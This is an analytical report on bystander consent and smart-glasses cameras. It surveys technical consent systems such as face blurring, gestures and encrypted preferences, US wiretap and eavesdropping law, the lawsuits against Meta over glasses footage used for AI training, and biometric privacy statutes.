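Training makes consent hard to revoke. A company can delete a bystander's footage completely before training, but deleting it afterwards doesn't undo the changes it made to the model's parameters. To make withdrawal meaningful, the company could wait, say, a month before training on new footage. The bystander would have time to reconsider, provided that they knew about the deadline.

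### How often can a wearer ask?

Asking people aloud meets more of the conditions for valid consent than any device does, at least among friends, but it is impractical in a crowd. A glasses user interviewed for *Mind the Gap* imagined having to get permission from 100 people at a tourist site. At ten seconds each, that would take about 17 minutes, and most of the crowd would have left by then.

The experts interviewed by Windl and colleagues considered an easier version of the problem, in which only the wearer has to consent. Their proposals range from explicit consent, such as a nod or a spoken word for each request, to implicit consent, where the device applies rules that the wearer set earlier or infers them from past behaviour. Physical controls, such as a slider on the frame or a belt with a knob for each type of data, fall in between. As the device decides more, the wearer has less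 to do but also less control. The experts generally preferred the designs that required less effort.

That is a reasonable trade-off for wearers, who can change the settings, but bystanders can't change the settings on someone else's glasses. To keep requests from piling up, some of the experts also suggested a time limit after which the system would confirm or reject them automatically. Automatic rejection is compatible with consent, but automatic confirmation would be risky for bystanders because it would treat people who didn't notice a request as having agreed to it.

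Continuous capture makes it even harder to ask bystanders for consent, because the wearer gives no command that could serve as a reminder to ask. *Black Mirror?* (2026) is about "lifelogging" cameras that summarise the whole day. Wearers of these cameras would have to ask whenever somebody new sat down, and probably again when the conversation turned to something private, such as a divorce.

### Hand signals, lamps and radio tags

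Because wearers can't ask everyone, several research groups have tried to let bystanders give or refuse consent without being asked. BlindSpot, which Al Aaraj and Markopoulou built on a Google phone, finds and tracks each face in the video and blurs the faces of people who refuse. The phone blurs them before it stores or sends the frame.

Bystanders can signal a refusal by swiping a hand across their face from left to right, and can lift it by swiping back. The software registers a swipe if the hand has moved far enough, relative to the width of the face, within the previous 300 milliseconds. This method is free and takes about 160 milliseconds, but it works only within three metres. Bystanders can instead wear a small LED that blinks a coded message, or carry an ultra-wideband tag, a radio transmitter whose distance and direction the phone can measure. The tag works in any light and suits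 groups, but is expensive and takes about two seconds. Participants in a small preliminary study strongly preferred the tag because it is discreet.

At the system's 30 frames per second, a two-second delay leaves the face visible in about 60 frames, compared with about five for the gesture. The time before the signal matters more than this delay, because a guest has to notice the camera first, and until then the glasses record the face as usual. The software also retains a face for only one second after last detecting it, so someone who bends down to pick up a napkin would presumably have to swipe again.

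Worn markers, such as clothing with a printed code or an infrared emitter, spare people from having to react in time, but people must put them on before they know whether they will meet a camera. *Mind the Gap* adds that a visible marker may itself reveal something about the person wearing it. Both kinds of marker work only if the camera is designed to respect them. The Privacy Mediation Cards, a set of design cards on camera privacy, include countermeasures that need no cooperation, such as infrared light or retroreflective material that spoils the picture. These can protect a person from a camera that would ignore their wishes, but they don't show what the person would have agreed to.

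With all of these devices except the countermeasures, a bystander who sends no signal counts as willing. They are opt-out systems.

### Phones that broadcast a preference

A phone could refuse automatically by sending a Bluetooth message that tells nearby cameras not to show its owner. *I-Pic* (Aditya, Sen and colleagues, 2016) explains that a camera receiving only this message wouldn't know which face belongs to the phone's owner, or whether the owner is in the picture at all, so it would have to apply the strictest message to everyone. The message therefore needs to come with a description of the owner's face. But if phones broadcast these descriptions openly, neighbours on the other side of a wall could identify people they had never seen.

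I-Pic gets around this in several steps:

1. The bystander gives photos of their face to a trusted program in the cloud, called an agent, and sets rules on the phone, such as "blur me at the gym".
2. The phone regularly broadcasts the current rule in encrypted form, together with the agent's address.
3. Another person's device takes a picture, finds the faces and computes a numerical description of each.
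4. That device's own agent and the bystander's agent compare the descriptions by secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data.
5. If a face matches, the device receives the key to that person's rule and applies it. It blurs any face that matches nobody.

The photographer can look at the unedited picture immediately but can't share it until the software has finished.

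Aditya and colleagues based the design on an online survey with 227 responses from people in 32 countries. Only 12.7 percent chose the same option, such as appearing or having their face obscured, in every situation, which is a good argument against a single permanent preference. As photographers, 96 percent said they cared about bystanders' privacy. The researchers concluded that courtesy would be enough to make people comply, and didn't try to stop photographers who wanted to cheat. That seems optimistic, since they recruited through their own mailing lists and social networks, and people can say they care about privacy in a survey without having to act on it.

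*Cardea* (Shu, Zheng and Hui, 2016), from the same year as I-Pic, has similar parts but the opposite default. Bystanders register their faces with a cloud server and choose rules based on location, type of scene and who else is in the picture. They can temporarily override these rules with a gesture, using an open palm for no and a victory sign for yes. If the server recognises nobody, it leaves the picture unchanged. I-Pic would thus blur a stranger who has never heard of either system, or a child without a phone, while Cardea would leave both fully visible.

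A standing rule can express real consent if the person understood it when setting it. But both systems let people choose only whether they appear in a picture, and someone who allowed photos in restaurants hasn't said anything about using those photos to train AI.

### Cameras that stop by themselves

Some designs try to avoid recording where it would do most harm, without asking bystanders for consent. In *PrivacEye*, Steil and colleagues (2018) fitted a mechanical shutter to the scene camera of a head-mounted eye tracker. Software uses the camera image and the wearer's eye movements to detect sensitive situations and close the shutter. The closed shutter blocks the camera's view, so the software relies only on changes in eye movement to determine when to reopen it.

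Bystanders can see and understand a physical shutter, unlike blurring. But the software that controls the shutter relies on the wearer's eye movements, not the bystander's. If a friend is telling a painful story and the wearer is bored, the software may well misjudge whether to close the shutter.

A simpler design uses location rules to switch off recording in places such as changing rooms. The glasses identify these places from a map or from a code that the camera reads on a sign at the door. Satellite positioning can't distinguish between floors, so a map-based rule for a clinic might also stop recording in the café downstairs.

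Neither approach obtains consent. That is a strength in a changing room, where nobody should have to deal with a consent request. The approaches offer little in an ordinary café, where most people wouldn't call the setting sensitive until the conversation turned to something private.

### Blurring first and asking afterwards

A group centered on researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences has reversed the usual default, so that everyone is blurred until they agree. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026) presents SITARA, a working prototype, and *See Me If You Can* (2026) reports interviews about a protocol of the same kind. A November 2026 survey of the field, *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, lists them as separate studies. The two papers use different methods, but their systems aren't independent. Yahya Khawaja is first author of both, and the group's code repository,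 SYSNET-LUMS's *Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses*, presents them as one project.

The glasses detect each face and blur it before anything leaves the device. They also encrypt the original face region and a face template, which is a set of numbers used to compare faces. The wearer's phone can lay a synthetic face over the blur to make the video look more natural. To restore a real face, the phone sends the encrypted template to a trusted third party, which decrypts it and looks for a match among registered people. If the matching person agrees, the third party releases the key, and the phone restores the face.

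The bystander's agreement to have their face restored is the least developed part of the prototype. *Artifact* (2026), the official description of the code, says that original faces return only after the bystander explicitly authorises it. In the repository, the software simulates the third party and assumes that the bystander has consented. The prototype therefore shows that the encryption and restoration work, but not how people would respond to the requests.

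The protection uses a lot of power. On a Raspberry Pi, a small inexpensive computer that stands in for the glasses, SYSNET-LUMS measured 40.00 joules for plain recording, 67.04 with blurring and encryption, and 112.05 with synthetic faces as well:

$$\frac{67.04}{40.00} \approx 1.68 \qquad\qquad \frac{112.05}{40.00} \approx 2.80$$

One glasses user interviewed for *Mind the Gap* said that a charge lasts for four ten-minute videos. If those ratios held on real glasses and recording used up the whole battery, the 40 minutes would shrink to about 24 with blurring and 14 with synthetic faces. Dedicated chips might make these times much longer. Average energy use in the tests also rose with the number of faces in view, from about 50 joules with none to 243 with five, so the battery would drain fastest when there are the most people to protect.

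For the interviews, nine wearers spent a week with an earlier model of Meta's camera glasses, and nine other people acted as bystanders. They saw footage that the researchers had run through the protocol. *See Me If You Can* reports that bystanders considered opt-in essential and wanted even stronger anonymisation. Wearers valued the safeguards but found the resulting footage visually limiting, and wanted to switch the protection on only where it was relevant. The participants came from one university group, and none had to answer consent requests over weeks of ordinary life. The researchers expect fatigue among both wearers and bystanders.

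*MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) extended SITARA to the whole body, because build and gait can identify a person whose face is hidden. Each key restores one person for one stretch of video, which fits the requirement that consent be specific. The paper doesn't test a consent procedure either. A cloud service also receives the bystander's altered pose, facial expression and apparent gender before the bystander has agreed, to generate a synthetic replacement.

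### Recognising people in order to leave them alone

Glasses that blur only the people who refuse consent must identify them, usually by face recognition, which requires those people to register their faces in a database. Someone hiding from a violent ex-partner has strong reasons both to refuse and to avoid registering.

In the simplest form, the software turns a face in the footage into a template $e$ and compares it with each registered template $t_i$, for example by the angle between them:

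$$s(e,t_i)=\frac{e\cdot t_i}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert t_i\rVert}$$

It declares a match if $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Any threshold produces some errors, and the default determines whom they affect. A missed match in Cardea leaves a registered person's face visible against their wishes, while in SITARA it only leaves a willing person blurred. SITARA can therefore use a high threshold, which also reduces the more serious error of asking the wrong person, who might then release somebody else's face.

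Blurring everyone lets a person refuse without registering. However, SITARA still computes a template of every face it captures so that the third party can find out whom to ask. An unregistered stranger would stay blurred, but an organisation they had never heard of would have checked their face against its database. That could itself be a problem under laws that restrict face templates.

BlindSpot avoids templates by checking whether a refusal signalled by gesture, light or radio comes from the same place as a face in the picture. The phone can then link the refusal to that face without identifying the person, but people must signal to each camera. I-Pic keeps the templates but hides them cryptographically, which works only as long as the two sides' agents don't collude.

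An easier way for friends to consent may be to scan a code on the wearer's phone and tap their own faces in the video, which wouldn't require a database. This wouldn't work for strangers, but there is little need to ask for their consent if they stay blurred.

### Twelve technologies and twenty raters

The second study in *Mind the Gap* compared such designs. Ten researchers and designers in human-computer interaction each spent about two hours with an experienced glasses user. They rated twelve technologies on seven-point scales and then chose among them for different settings. Four of the technologies signal recording, four let bystanders agree or refuse, and two work automatically. The last two are meant to deter abuse through consequences after capture. One adds a watermark to the recording that gives the device and the time, and the other has platforms notify registered people when their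 faces appear in uploaded footage.

Automatically switching off recording by location scored highest for privacy, with 6.8 from the researchers and 6.0 from the users. Automatic face blurring scored 5.6 and 5.4. A platform that sends permission requests to bystanders' phones scored about the same as blurring, with 5.6 and 5.8, but users gave it only 2.6 for convenience.

For public places, 80 percent of participants chose a ring of lights around the lens that would turn green for AI use, and none of the users chose gestures. Permission requests had more support in workplaces and similar settings, and location rules were the most popular choice for places such as gyms and changing rooms.

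Several participants objected to consent technology on principle. One user said gestures shift the burden to the victim, and another asked why people couldn't simply tell the wearer not to record them. A researcher feared that a platform matching uploaded faces with registered people would create "an extremely dangerous dataset".

The study had no separate group of bystanders, which weakens its conclusions about what they need. For example, its participants were enthusiastic about lights, but most bystanders in the same paper's survey didn't consider the current light sufficient. With ten people in each group, the exact scores mean little. The objections are more useful because they would apply to almost any system that requires bystanders to act.

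### Who does the work, and what reaches training

The table compares the designs. The last column assumes that the company receives only what the device releases after processing.

| Design | If the bystander does nothing | Who bears the burden | Main failure | Effect on training use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking aloud | Depends on the wearer | Both | Too many people, or too awkward to refuse | Covers training only if the wearer mentions it |
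| Gestures, LEDs and tags (BlindSpot) | Face visible | Bystander | Signal comes too late or not at all | Hides the faces of people who refuse in time |
| Registered rules (Cardea) | Face visible | Bystander, who must register a face | Unrecognised people stay visible | Hides only recognised people whose rules or gestures require it |
| Encrypted broadcast (I-Pic) | Face blurred | Wearer, who must wait; bystanders who want to appear | Wearer uses another camera | Keeps most strangers' faces out |
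| Shutter or location rule (PrivacEye) | Recorded unless the device judges the situation sensitive | Wearer, who loses the camera | Device misjudges the place or moment | No footage from protected situations, no change elsewhere |
| Blurring with restoration (SITARA) | Face blurred | Wearer, through battery life and altered video; bystanders who get requests | Wrong match, or body still recognisable | Keeps faces out until someone restores them |

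None of these systems has a separate permission for training, and face restoration shows why one is needed. A friend may agree to restoration only to look normal in a holiday film, but once the phone has put the face back, the wearer has an ordinary video and can share it with an AI assistant.

No camera glasses on sale appear to include any of the consent systems in the table. *Mind the Gap* reports that gestures and markers are still concepts and prototypes, and that broadcast preferences need an industry-wide standard that doesn't exist. Meta's glasses have a recording light, a check for whether someone has covered it, and privacy settings for the wearer.

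SYSNET-LUMS argues that manufacturers would benefit from consent systems, because permission would make recording legitimate and reduce the stigma of wearing a camera. That may persuade a company whose customers are often told to leave bars. But these systems would shorten battery life and alter faces in buyers' videos, while mostly benefiting people who didn't buy the camera. Manufacturers probably won't add them until a regulator requires them or enough places refuse to admit glasses without them.

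## Interception: US wiretap and eavesdropping law

California adopted its eavesdropping law in 1967, and Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act a year later. Legislators were thinking of telephone taps and hidden microphones, but lawyers are now using both laws against smart glasses. They are among the few American laws that can make it illegal to record a person who hasn't agreed.

### Sound is protected, but pictures mostly aren't

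The Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting a communication, which means using a device to acquire its contents. The U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions* limits contents to information about the substance, purport or meaning of what someone communicates. Until 1986 the definition also covered who was talking and the fact that they were talking, but Congress deleted those words. A silent picture of the wearer and a friend at lunch shows who met whom, which no longer counts as contents.

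In *United States v. Torres* (1984), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the Act does not regulate silent video surveillance. Lip-reading software might be an exception. Since 1986 an interception has not had to be "aural", so software that works out a guest's words from silent footage could arguably acquire the contents of a conversation.

California's courts have been less consistent. *Statutory Criminal Law*, Without My Consent's guide to the state's privacy offences, notes a disagreement over whether filming sexual activity without any conversation captures a "communication". In *People v. Gibbons* (1989), an appeals court decided that it did. In *People v. Drennan* (2000), another appeals court ruled that the eavesdropping law didn't cover soundless pictures from a hidden camera in a school office.

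*Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes an allegation against Meta that a man left his glasses on a bedside table and they kept recording while his partner came in and changed her clothes. The footage allegedly went to workers in Kenya for labelling. If she said nothing, she probably has no claim under the Wiretap Act, although most people would rather have a stranger hear a trivial conversation than watch them undress.

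When the wearer in the café asks about a dish on the menu, these laws therefore don't cover the picture, but they may cover any speech the glasses send with it. One of the first questions in a lawsuit would be how much speech the glasses sent.

### One-party consent

Speech across a table counts as an "oral communication" under the Act if the speaker shows "an expectation that such communication is not subject to interception" and the circumstances justify it. The Justice Department's *1044. Definitions*, part of a manual for prosecutors, says that according to the legislative history, the expectation is normally justified in a home or an office, but not in a jail cell or an open field. A café is somewhere in between, and a court would probably consider how crowded it was and how quietly people spoke.

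Even a private conversation gets limited protection. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2511. Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a private person may record a conversation if they take part in it or one participant has agreed beforehand, a rule known as one-party consent. Violations can bring up to five years in prison, and the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* adds that victims can sue for damages and legal fees.

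The same section also bans anyone from using the contents of a conversation that they know, or have reason to know, was intercepted illegally. That could apply to a company that trains a model on illegal recordings. But if the wearer recorded the friend lawfully, the Wiretap Act doesn't prevent the company from training on the recording.

A BBC investigation in January 2026, which Barnes & Thornburg summarise, reported that a man wearing smart glasses started a conversation with a 21-year-old woman on her lunch break and secretly filmed it. The video, which included her phone number, got 1.3 million views on TikTok, and she was flooded with calls. In an American state with one-party consent, the recording itself would normally have been legal because the man was part of the conversation.

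One party's consent is not enough if the recorder's purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). Plaintiffs often argue that a company recorded people in order to invade their privacy. In a brief to a federal appeals court, the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce (2025) replies that Congress had blackmail and espionage in mind, not ordinary business practices, and that the interception itself can't count as the crime or tort.

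The second argument is fairly convincing, since one-party consent would mean little if making the recording could itself count as the wrongful purpose. In *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, likewise looked at what the recorder intended to do with the recording. Plaintiffs would therefore have to show that training on someone's private remarks is itself a tort, which is far from established.

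### Stricter rules in California and Oregon

California requires everyone's consent to record a conversation only if the conversation is confidential. *CA Penal Code § 632* (2024) treats a conversation as confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants it "confined to the parties thereto". It excludes public gatherings and any other situation in which the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. The leading case is *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), which Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications* mentions. The court asked whether a party could reasonably expect that nobody was overhearing or recording the conversation.

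A first violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment or both. Under California's *Penal Code § 637.2* (2025), victims can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, even if they suffered no actual damage. If glasses illegally recorded 100,000 people once each, damages would total $500 million, which explains why class action lawyers are interested.

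Phone calls get more protection. If the wearer records a call taken through the glasses, everyone on the line must consent, even if the call isn't confidential. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021) describes this rule for mobile and cordless phones.

Oregon requires notice instead of consent. Nobody may use a device to obtain any part of a face-to-face conversation unless all participants "are specifically informed". Philomath News, a local news site, reports exceptions, such as those for life-threatening felonies and police officers on duty.

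Project Veritas, a conservative group that makes undercover recordings, challenged this rule as a violation of free speech. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the law was invalid because it restricted speech based on its content (Ikuta, 2023, *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*). In January 2025, a larger panel of the same court reversed that result by a vote of 9–2, with Christen writing for the majority and Lee dissenting (Christen, Bennett and Lee, 2025, *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*). The majority called the rule a "relatively modest notice requirement" (ABA Journal, *Oregon law barring secret audio recordings does not violate First Amendment*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stands.

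The Rutherford Institute (2025), a civil liberties group, raised the serious concern that reporters could face prosecution for the methods they use to break important stories. Project Veritas's *Petition* (2025) to the Supreme Court disputed that the state had a strong interest in the privacy of conversations held in public. But an undercover reporter needs secrecy, and someone using smart glasses to ask about a menu doesn't, so even a court that sympathised with the reporter could uphold a notice rule for glasses.

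### The same lunch in three cities

New York follows the one-party rule. The table shows how the law would probably apply to the café scene in New York City, San Francisco and Portland, Oregon. The Wiretap Act applies in all three cities, and California and Oregon add their stricter rules.

| What the glasses capture | New York | San Francisco | Portland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's remarks to the wearer | Legal if the wearer chose to record and had no criminal or tortious purpose | Illegal without the friend's consent, if the conversation was confidential | Illegal unless the wearer told the friend |
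| Conversation at the next table | Illegal only if the speakers had a justified expectation of privacy | Illegal only if confidential, which is doubtful within earshot | Probably illegal unless someone told the speakers |
| A silent picture | Legal under wiretap law | Mostly outside the eavesdropping law | Outside the recording law |

The stranger at the next table has less protection in San Francisco than California's reputation for strict privacy law might suggest. A conversation isn't confidential if the speakers can expect that someone may overhear them, which is usually the case within earshot of other guests. The same applies to the friend if the tables are close together. The all-party consent requirement therefore gives strong protection in a living room but perhaps none in a busy café.

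California's definition could also cover fewer conversations as the glasses spread. If so many people wear them that guests reasonably expect to be recorded, less of what they say will count as confidential, even though nobody agreed to the change. Oregon avoids this problem because its rule depends on what the wearer told people, not on what they should have expected.

A recording light might not be enough in Oregon, because it is hard to argue that speakers were specifically informed if they didn't see the light or didn't know what it meant. The wearer can tell a friend at lunch in a few seconds, but telling everyone within range of the microphones could take much longer.

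California's law also requires the recording to be intentional. In *People v. Superior Court (Smith)* (1969), the state's Supreme Court held that a person meets this requirement by either wanting to record a confidential conversation or knowing with substantial certainty that their equipment will do so. A wearer who asks the glasses about soup at lunch with a friend may not have thought about the friend's voice being recorded. That would be much harder to claim if the glasses were recording continuously.

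Both the federal and the California statute exempt hearing aids, so a wearer with impaired hearing could use glasses that amplify a friend's voice enough to bring their hearing up to normal. Because the exemptions were made for devices that help someone hear, they would be a weak defence for a company that kept the sound to train a model. Neither statute has a similar exemption for blind wearers, but they need one less because the pictures that help them are mostly outside these laws.

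### Is the company a tool or an eavesdropper?

Meta also receives what the wearer records. Whether Meta breaks the law may depend on whether a court treats it as the wearer's equipment or as another listener.

In New York this rarely matters for the friend's remarks, because the wearer is a party to the conversation and the wearer's consent can cover the company too, provided it is real. If Meta failed to tell wearers that the glasses were sending it background conversation, arguably no one in the conversation agreed to that. The friend's protection would then depend on how well Meta had informed the wearer, even though the friend never saw the terms.

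The question matters more in California, where *Penal Code § 631* penalises anyone who reads or learns the contents of certain communications without the consent of all parties. Courts don't apply this to the parties, since people can't eavesdrop on their own conversations. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man who taped his own phone call did not violate the section, but in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a lawyer who listened in on an extension phone at one party's request could be liable. A cloud service resembles the tape recorder because it works for a customer, but it also resembles the lawyer because it is a separate entity that can use the audio it receives.

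The federal trial court in San Francisco has produced two competing tests, mostly in cases about websites and call centres.

In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the diet company Noom had used software from FullStory to record what visitors did on its website. The judge compared FullStory to a tape recorder. It stored the data on its own servers for Noom to analyse, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that it used the data for itself. The judge therefore treated FullStory as an extension of Noom and not an eavesdropper, an approach lawyers call the extension test.

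*Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) involved similar software on an insurance website. Judge Charles Breyer thought the extension test misread the statute. Section 631 already has a separate clause against using information from an illegal interception. If plaintiffs also had to prove use to show that a vendor was a third party, that clause would add nothing. Breyer asked instead whether the vendor was capable of using the recording for its own purposes, whether or not it did.

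*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied this capability test to AI. People who had called companies such as Verizon alleged that a Google service listened to their calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agents. Google argued that its terms did not let it train on the calls without its business customers' permission. Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its models, and at that stage it didn't matter whether Google had done so.

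Training can decide the matter because it gives the company its own use for the recording. Unlike a tape recorder, a model may improve when it is trained on what people say, and the company can then sell the improved model to others.

Other judges have followed the same approach. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston let a caller's lawsuit against ConverseNow proceed after the company's AI assistant had answered a call to Domino's Pizza, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) confirms that she chose the capability test over the extension test. Holland & Knight (2026) surveyed rulings on AI tools from the following months and found that many, but not all, favoured the plaintiffs. These decisions concern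 whether a case may proceed, so they don't establish that any of the companies broke the law.

The capability test fits the wording of section 631 better, but it covers almost any cloud company, because almost any could technically use its customers' recordings, even one that has promised never to do so. If that promise has no legal effect, careful companies have less reason to make it. A court could reduce the problem by asking whether the company's contracts and technical design prevent other uses. Glasses that processed speech on the device and sent nothing elsewhere should pass either test.

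The choice of test may make little difference for Meta. The company says it may review data from its assistant to improve its products, which is a use for its own purposes, so it would have trouble being treated as a tape recorder even under *Graham v. Noom*. The tests would lead to different results for a wearer who had opted out of training, or for a rival manufacturer that promised not to train on anyone's footage.

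These cases still don't fit the café perfectly. Section 631 mainly concerns communications that travel over wires or between places, and the friend is speaking across a table. Section 632 fits better because it covers face-to-face conversations, but plaintiffs must show that the conversation was confidential.

AI note-taking apps are a closer comparison. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* describes a suit filed in July 2026 against Granola, whose software captures conversations. The complaint alleges that Granola uses them to train AI by default. Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that the data can't be extracted once training is complete. Barnes & Thornburg see one-party consent as a significant hurdle for the federal claim, because only the Granola user has to agree. Friends recorded by someone wearing a camera would face the same hurdle if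 they sued under federal law.

### *Bartone v. Meta*

The main American case about Meta's glasses began as a dispute over advertising. On 4 March 2026, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California sued Meta and Luxottica of America in federal court in San Francisco. They alleged that slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" misled buyers, because contractors could view the footage. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg lists claims for false advertising, fraud, breach of contract and violations of consumer law. None is a wiretap claim, and all concern people who bought the glasses.

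By 26 March the case had nineteen named plaintiffs and a 180-page complaint, the *Bartone v Meta and Luxottica first amended complaint* (2026), before Judge Edward Chen. Other buyers and users had filed their own suits in the meantime, and several of these did rely on wiretap law:

- *Koshari v. Meta* (2026), brought by a Florida man who had received the glasses as a gift, combines the federal Act with Florida's recording law.
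- The *Canady v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026) alleges violations of the federal Act and California's privacy statute.
- The *Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc. Complaint* (2026) makes a federal claim and one under section 631.

Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that tracks such cases, lists other suits from the same month, two of which also name the contractor Sama as a defendant.

On 31 August, the plaintiffs in *Bartone* amended their complaint to include bystanders who had never bought or worn the glasses. They allege that no bystander anywhere had an opportunity to consent to Meta capturing, reviewing and labelling their data and building it into its AI systems (reported in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*). They also argue that even a bystander who agrees to be recorded "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data", because Meta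 never told bystanders about it (quoted in Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). This argument applies the ordinary principle that consent to one use doesn't cover another, and it is the most persuasive part of the bystanders' case.

According to MLex's *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that Meta's system for anonymizing faces doesn't work. Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them. It also pointed to its filters and said many other companies review AI data in the same way. Sama has said it isn't aware of any workflow where its staff review sexual content or where faces consistently remain unblurred.

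Meta's main defence is disclosure. Fortune quotes the company's statement that its privacy policy mentions review by contractors. This defence could work well against people who accepted the policy. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over Meta's alleged capture of Facebook users' voice data because the plaintiff had agreed to its use when he opened an account. But the bystanders in *Bartone* didn't have to accept anything before someone recorded them.

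A class action by bystanders would be hard to organise because most of them don't know that anyone recorded them, and Meta's logs are organised by wearer. Finding the class members might require matching faces or voices in the footage, which would be an awkward request in a privacy case. A wiretap claim would also raise the question of whether each person could expect their conversation to be private. Someone who whispered in a kitchen may have a stronger claim than someone who shouted in a bar, and courts are reluctant to certify a class when members' circumstances differ so much. Claims about Meta's general practice of sending footage for review would be easier to decide for the whole class.

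By October the case was a consolidated suit and the bystander class was still only proposed, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*. The plaintiffs' allegations remained unresolved.

More claims followed in the autumn. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that over 70 users were suing Meta in September. Sellers's *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (2026) describes a 230-page complaint that combines wiretap claims with a product defect claim. A defect claim might suit the bedside case better than a wiretap claim, since it wouldn't require anyone to have spoken. Sellers adds that insurers are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI, so manufacturers may have to pay more of any damages themselves.

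### Recording without the wake phrase

In October 2026 another user filed a proposed class action in California. He alleges that his glasses recorded several of his conversations even though he hadn't said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*.

If the glasses do start recording by themselves, Meta would lose its best federal defence, which is that a party to the conversation agreed to the recording. Meta can say this when the wearer asks the assistant a question, but in a false start neither the wearer nor the friend has chosen to record. Meta could still argue that the wearer accepted occasional false starts by agreeing to its terms.

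Meta could also argue that the recordings were accidents, because the Wiretap Act covers only intentional interception. False starts were rare in the Hamburg tests, which supports this argument. But one uncorrected false start per pair per year would still mean seven million recordings from the glasses reportedly sold in 2025 alone. If Meta knew about such errors and kept the recordings, the accident argument would be harder to make. Apple faced similar claims about its assistant Siri and settled for $95 million without admitting wrongdoing.

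### What the laws leave out

Wiretap and eavesdropping laws don't protect a child at the next table who is filmed but says nothing. They mostly don't protect a stranger's face, or the fact that the stranger was in a café with someone. They also regulate how a company gets a recording much more than what it does with it afterwards. When one-party consent makes the recording legal, these laws set no separate condition for human review, storage or training.

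Other claims can cover some of what wiretap and eavesdropping law misses. In *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), an undercover reporter wore a camera hidden in a hat while working at a telephone psychic service. The eavesdropping claim failed because the employees could expect colleagues to overhear them. But California's Supreme Court held that being visible and audible to colleagues doesn't automatically prevent someone from suing a reporter for intrusion over secret filming. Intrusion requires conduct highly offensive to a reasonable person, so the woman in the bedroom might well succeed with such a claim, while a stranger in the background of a photo of a menu probably wouldn't.

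No state appears to have enacted a recording law specifically for smart glasses. California's legislature has passed SB 690, a bill to amend the state's privacy statute, but Zullo and Knisely explain in *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690* that it deals with website tracking. If the governor signs the bill, only the state's attorney general will be able to bring certain tracking claims. The bill does not target the statute's provisions on recorded conversations.

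To regulate camera glasses, a legislature could start by extending Oregon's notice rule from sound to pictures. The extended rule would also cover every holiday photo with a stranger in the background, but limiting it to footage that a device sends to a company would avoid most of that problem. The limited rule would still require a blind wearer to notify everyone in view before asking the glasses what is in the room, unless the legislature exempted pictures that the company deletes after answering.

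## Biometric identifiers: US law on faces and voices

Wiretap law mostly doesn't cover silent pictures of strangers, but a few states regulate what a company computes from the faces in them. Illinois has the strictest of these laws and has produced most of the case law. Texas and Washington also have such laws. Meta's AI terms single out residents of Illinois and Texas, presumably because of these statutes.

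### From a picture to a name

Arguments about face recognition often confuse four things. A picture of a face is only pixels. Face detection locates a face in the picture without determining whose it is. A face template is the set of numbers that recognition software computes from the face. Matching it with a stored template identifies the person only if the stored template has a name attached.

The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) describes how Facebook's former Tag Suggestions feature recognised faces. The software looked for faces in an uploaded photo, cropped, centred and scaled them, and turned each one into a string of numbers that Facebook called a face signature. It then compared the signature with the templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition. Other systems stop much earlier in this process. PPC Land reports that Meta's glasses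 system detects faces to cover them with a masking circle before it stores some images locally, which doesn't require knowing who anyone is.

Voices work similarly. A recording of the friend's remarks is only sound, and software can detect speech in it without identifying the speaker. A voiceprint captures traits such as pitch and cadence, and matching it with a stored voiceprint can identify the speaker by name. Transcribing the remarks doesn't require a voiceprint, but attributing each one to the right guest may require something close to it.

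### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, defines biometric identifiers as retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height or hair colour. A photo of the child in the café is therefore not an identifier, and neither is the assistant's description of a small child with red hair at the next table. BIPA separately covers "biometric information", meaning information based on an identifier and used to identify someone.

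A template made from a photo can count as a scan of face geometry, even though the law excludes photographs themselves. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Chicago rejected companies' argument that the exclusion must also cover anything computed from a photograph.

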